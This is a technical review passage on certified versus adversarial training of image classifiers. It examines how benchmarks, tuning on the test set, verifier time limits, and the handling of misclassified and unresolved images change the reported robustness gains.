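The certified methods in the study don't use adversarial examples, and adding them closes much of the gap in accuracy under attack. In the comparison by Mao and colleagues at 2/255, this accuracy was 56.10% for IBP training, 67.69% for MTL-IBP and 72.41% for PGD training, so MTL-IBP closed about 70% of the gap between IBP and PGD training. At 8/255, the three methods were within a point of one another, but PGD training was a weak baseline there. EDAC, a newer adversarial training method, reached 42.48%, more than 6 points above MTL-IBP.

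### Certified training as an aid to adversarial training

De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, asked whether the interval term could improve resistance to attack if tuned for that purpose. They focused on training with single-step attacks, which takes little compute but can fail through catastrophic overfitting, where a network resists the single-step attack it trained on but its accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero.

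They used Exp-IBP, a relative of MTL-IBP that multiplies the two losses instead of adding them:

L = L_adv^(1 − α) · L_IBP^α

With suitable tuning, Exp-IBP prevented catastrophic overfitting in common test settings. In a few of them, it matched or beat five-step PGD training while using only single-step attacks. It did relatively better on shallower networks and with longer training. Under those conditions, even networks trained with pure IBP were more robust to attack than those trained with ten-step PGD at large radii on CIFAR-10. The interval term can therefore improve real robustness, but only in some settings. These results come from attacks, so they don't show how much certified accuracy rose.

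In one experiment, De Palma, Durand and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on adversarial examples with no interval term in the loss, using attacks of one, five or ten steps, and then computed each network's interval loss. More attack steps gave a lower interval loss. With five or ten steps, the interval loss also fell as the training radius grew, whereas with a single step it rose. They attribute the difference to multi-step attacks making the network closer to linear around each image, which tightens the bounds.

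Stronger adversarial training can thus improve even the crudest bound as a side effect. The comparison covers only kinds of adversarial training, so it doesn't measure the improvement over standard training. A lower interval loss doesn't guarantee that intervals can certify even one image.

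## How benchmarks and reporting choices change the measured gain

Most of the gains described so far come from separate papers, each with its own baselines, verifier and way of averaging. Recalculating the published figures with other reasonable choices shrinks most of the large gains on small fully connected networks but doesn't remove them. Gains of a few per cent are less reliable, and one turns into a loss.

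### What the shared benchmarks can settle

Researchers working on certified training often copy a rival method's published score instead of retraining the method, even when the two evaluations used different verifiers and time limits. Mao and colleagues built CTBench to remove these differences. They train every method in one code base, with one architecture and systematically tuned settings, and check all the certified methods with the same verifier.

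Treating the methods equally often helped the older ones most. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the published certified accuracies were 93.10% for IBP training and 93.62% for the best newer method. In CTBench, they are 93.80% and 93.95%, so the newer methods' lead fell from 0.52 to 0.15 percentage points.

CTBench is a good basis for ranking certified training methods, but it can't show how much adversarial training alone improves on standard training because it lacks usable certified figures for either.

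Carlini's team and Bosman and colleagues, who used exact verifiers, disagreed about whether adversarial training slows verification down, and neither team published counts of unstable units at a common radius. Mao and colleagues' estimates of these counts on MNIST, at radii of 0.1 and 0.3, help with this question. They fed each network 50 noisy copies of an image and recorded which units switched on or off. Far fewer units switched after adversarial training than after standard training, and fewer still after certified training. When the training and test radius were both 0.1, the certified method IBP left about a third as many unstable units as the adversarial method EDAC.

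This suggests that adversarial training makes a network easier to verify at a fixed radius and that the extra time-outs in the later experiment came from searching at larger radii. But the evidence is indirect, because sampling misses units that rarely switch, and a verifier's wider estimates make it count more units as unstable.

The other shared benchmark is VNN-COMP, an annual competition that ranks verifiers, not training methods. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) lists thirteen tools, which the organisers ran on cloud machines of equal cost. Each task consists of a fixed network, a property to prove and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

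Under these rules, a fragile network can yield more points than a robust one, because tools may quickly find adversarial examples on the first and run out of time on the second. The scores therefore do not measure which network is more robust, even on the 2026 benchmark challenging_certified_training_2026, where the tools compete as they do on any other. The time limits are also much tighter than in the research described earlier. They can total at most six hours per benchmark, or 3.6 minutes each for 100 images, whereas Bosman and colleagues allowed an hour per query.

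The competition drives progress in verifiers and makes their answers more trustworthy. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the stated input limits, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required counterexamples to satisfy those limits exactly.

Verifiers have improved, so anyone who compares an old bound for standard training with a new one for adversarial training will attribute some of the verifier's improvement to the training.

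### Equal tuning and the whole trade-off

A certified training method can usually gain certified accuracy by giving up clean accuracy, so each method has a trade-off curve between the two. Reporting one network per method compares a single arbitrary point from each curve. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compares the curves themselves.

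For each method and radius, an automated search of 300 training runs varied the learning rate, the training radius, the weight on the bound and many other settings together. A fast incomplete verifier scored each network. The search kept the Pareto front, which is the set of networks for which no other network was at least as good on both clean and certified accuracy and better on one. A complete verifier then checked the networks on the front, or a selection of them where several were nearly identical.

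The main comparison covers IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, and omits standard training and adversarial training alone. SABR and MTL-IBP become adversarial training at some settings, but the search excluded such results by requiring, for example, at least 40% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The study therefore shows the effect of adversarial examples only when they are added to certified training.

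The table gives MTL-IBP's lead over the two methods that use no adversarial examples. For each method, the last column uses the network with the highest certified accuracy in Kaulen and colleagues' tables.

| MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy, in points | Earlier papers | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, over IBP | 10.4 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, over CROWN-IBP | 9.3 | 7.3 | 3.6 |
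| CIFAR-10, 8/255, over IBP | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, over CROWN-IBP | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, over IBP | 8.2 | 7.9 | 9.1 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, over CROWN-IBP | 8.2 | 5.6 | 8.5 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, training on adversarial examples still beats plain IBP training, but its lead over the best method without adversarial examples is half what it was in CTBench. Its lead in clean accuracy over CROWN-IBP shrinks even more, from 11.2 points to 3.5. CROWN-IBP improved partly because Kaulen and colleagues dropped a shortcut that saves computation by bounding the loss directly instead of bounding each difference between class scores. They also found that both older methods, IBP and CROWN-IBP, did better when training kept more weight on the clean loss, a setting that later papers had abandoned.

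At 8/255, adversarial examples add almost nothing to certified accuracy. IBP and CROWN-IBP even gave the best results among networks with higher clean accuracy. The same holds on MNIST at 0.3, where the best network in the table reaches 94.00% certified accuracy when trained with IBP and 93.73% with MTL-IBP.

Kaulen and colleagues summarise earlier advances as less pronounced than people assumed, but this is true mainly at large radii. On TinyImageNet, tuning helped MTL-IBP more than it helped the older methods, and they conclude that the improvements at small radii were larger than assumed, especially in clean accuracy.

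The search may also have underestimated MTL-IBP at 2/255. It used a fast verifier to select networks, and that verifier's ranking of the ten MTL-IBP networks on that front correlated weakly with the complete verifier's (rank correlation 0.33). At 8/255 the correlation was 0.98.

#### Tuning on the test set

Researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test set, which Kaulen and colleagues call "clearly problematic". They did the same in their main experiments so that others could compare the figures, then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training set held out for tuning. Every front at 2/255 and nearly every front at 8/255 was worse than the one tuned on the test set. If the networks then trained on only the remaining four fifths, some of that drop came from having less data.

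Tuning on the test set inflates every method's score, but probably not equally. A method with more settings has more chances to fit the test images by luck. SABR and MTL-IBP add the attack's size, number of steps and step length to the usual settings, so tuning on the test set may exaggerate how much adversarial examples contribute.

#### The time limit

Complete verification is slow even for networks trained to be easy to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to check the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255. Reducing the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and left the Pareto front unchanged. They recommend using short limits in future comparisons.

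That advice suits comparisons among certified training methods but would be unfair to adversarial training. Verifying the PGD-trained MNIST network of Xiao and colleagues took nearly 50 minutes per image on average. Under a limit of 100 seconds, most of those images would count as failures even if the network were robust on them. Short limits understate the gain from adversarial training, so a fair report would show how the share of certified images grows as the limit rises.

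### Images that the network already gets wrong

Mean certified bounds usually leave out misclassified images, which favours the less accurate network. Counting each mistake as a bound of zero corrects for this:

mean over all images = mean over correct images × share of images classified correctly

Bosman and colleagues report how many of their 100 test images each network classified correctly, so the correction is easy to apply. On the MNIST network relu_4_1024, the mean was 0.073 on 93 images after standard training and 0.290 on 77 images after PGD training. Over all 100 images, the means become 0.068 and 0.223, and the gain falls from a factor of 4.0 to 3.3. The next table shows the same correction for all four fully connected networks in their main comparison.

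| Mean bound over all 100 images | Standard | FGSM | PGD | PGD gain, correct images only | PGD gain, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST nn | 0.025 | 0.155 | 0.206 | 8.6× | 8.2× |
| MNIST relu_4_1024 | 0.068 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 4.0× | 3.3× |
| GTSRB 6_256 | 0.0067 | 0.0163 | 0.0186 | 3.4× | 2.8× |
| GTSRB 7_1024 | 0.0062 | 0.0092 | 0.0117 | 2.1× | 1.9× |

PGD training still raises every mean, but by less. The GTSRB ratios are approximate because the published means have only three decimal places. On relu_4_1024, PGD training no longer has any lead over FGSM training, because the FGSM-trained network classified all 100 images correctly.

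The main table may have repeated the training figures by mistake for the standard version of relu_4_1024, but this would matter little. The paper's other test figures for that network, a mean of 0.068 on 97 images, give a corrected gain of 3.4 instead of 3.3.

Counting mistakes as zero can also increase a gain. On nn, FGSM training made the network more accurate as well as more robust, and this correction raises the gain from 5.6 to 6.2.

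Another option is to average only over images that both networks classify correctly. This separates robustness from accuracy but drops the images on which the networks differ most, so this average should be reported alongside the mean over all images.

### Images that the verifier never resolves

Some images get no bound because every query on them fails. Excluding these images usually makes adversarial training look better than it is, because it tends to produce more of them.

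The clearest case is the fully connected CIFAR-10 network that Bosman and colleagues tested but excluded from further analysis. The verifier failed on 30% of correctly classified images after standard training, 51% after FGSM training and 62% after PGD training. On the images it resolved, the mean bound was 0.002 after standard training and 0.006 after PGD training, a threefold gain. But these means cover only 40 and 18 images respectively. Counting the other images as zero gives about 0.0008 and 0.0011, a gain of roughly a third. Because the published means are rounded, there may have been no gain.

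On convMedG, the convolutional MNIST network, the same correction reverses the result. PGD training at a radius of 0.1 appeared to raise the mean bound by 5%, from 0.127 to 0.133. The second figure covers 84 images, and the paper lists another 16 on which every query failed. If they count as zero, the PGD mean is 0.112, which is 12% lower than the standard one. (A separate table lists no unresolved images for this network, so the true correction may be smaller.)

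Neither treatment shows how robust the unresolved images are, and this version of convMedG resisted attacks much better than the standard one did. A good report would therefore give two means, one counting each unresolved image as zero and one using the distance to the nearest adversarial example an attack found for it. If the lower mean for adversarial training exceeds the upper mean for standard training, the unresolved images can't explain the gain.

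### Small samples and lucky training runs

Testing few images adds noise but doesn't favour either kind of training. Bosman and colleagues measured the noise on five standard MNIST networks by comparing their 100 training images with 400 others. The largest difference between the two means was 0.005, on a network with a mean of about 0.07. An error of that size is too small to explain a threefold or fourfold gain, but it is comparable to the difference of 0.006 on convMedG. Bosman and colleagues also didn't repeat the check on adversarially trained networks, whose bounds could vary more.

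Certified accuracy is noisier on small samples. If the true certified accuracy is near 50%, the standard error is 5 points with 100 images and half a point with 10,000. Testing networks on the same images cancels much of this error when comparing them, because images that are hard for one network tend to be hard for others. Mao and colleagues found 452 MNIST test images that none of six certified training methods could certify at ε = 0.3. They would expect no such images if the methods failed independently.

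Results also vary with the randomness of training, which more images don't remove. Kaulen and colleagues retrained their selected networks from three random seeds and found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points. They therefore treat differences of less than half a point from earlier results as insignificant, and some published improvements in certified training are smaller than that.

When researchers train many networks and publish the best, random variation between runs biases the comparison towards the method they tried most often. Averaging several new runs at the chosen settings would remove most of this bias.

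### The choice of radius and norm

For a fixed pair of networks, the gain in certified accuracy depends on the test radius. Both networks are robust on nearly all correctly classified images at a very small radius, and neither is robust at a very large one, so the gain peaks in between. *Veriphi* reports that on CIFAR-10, PGD training leads standard training by 12 points at a radius of 0.001 and by 67 points at 0.004. An author can make adversarial training look best by choosing a radius that the training attacks covered but the standard network rarely withstands.

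The training radius is another source of bias. Kaulen and colleagues found that, for several methods, training at a larger radius than the test radius strongly affected the balance between clean and certified accuracy. If only one method in a comparison may use a larger training radius, part of its lead may come from the radius, as may be true of PGD's lead over FGSM on MNIST. Training each method at several radii and reporting certified accuracy at several others would separate the effect of the method from that of the training radius.

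Mao and colleagues measure robustness only in the ℓ∞ norm because, they explain, no deterministic certified training method for other norms scales well enough. Kaulen and colleagues also measure it only in ℓ∞. Adversarial training probably looks best when the certificate uses the same norm as the training attacks. After training on ℓ∞ attacks, the ℓ2 radius fell in the linear example but rose in Hein and Andriushchenko's networks, so results in one norm don't show whether a gain would hold in other norms.

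### Clean accuracy and the bound together

Counting mistakes as zero still understates how serious they are, because it treats an error on an unmodified image like a correct answer that a tiny change could overturn. Most users would mind the first far more. A single average can't reflect this preference, so papers have to report clean accuracy alongside the bound. Bosman and colleagues' results for relu_4_1024 show how much the choice of score matters.

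| MNIST relu_4_1024 | Standard | FGSM at 0.2 | PGD at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94% | 98% | 78% |
| Mean certified bound, correct images only | 0.073 | 0.223 | 0.290 |
| Mean certified bound, all images | 0.068 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Accuracy under PGD attack at 0.2 | 0.1% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| Accuracy under PGD attack at 0.3 | 0.0% | 15.4% | 63.2% |

Both kinds of adversarial training clearly beat standard training on the bound, but which of the two is better depends on the measure. FGSM training gives the most accurate classifier, and PGD training gives the highest mean bound under the usual convention. When misclassified examples count as zero, the two have the same mean bound. They still differ greatly at a perturbation size of 0.3, where the attack reduces the FGSM-trained classifier's accuracy to 15.4%, so no verifier could certify more than 15.4% of the test set at that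 size.

Bosman and colleagues recommend publishing the full distribution of bounds. Readers could redo the comparison at any radius if they had that distribution along with clean accuracy and the numbers of misclassified and unresolved images.
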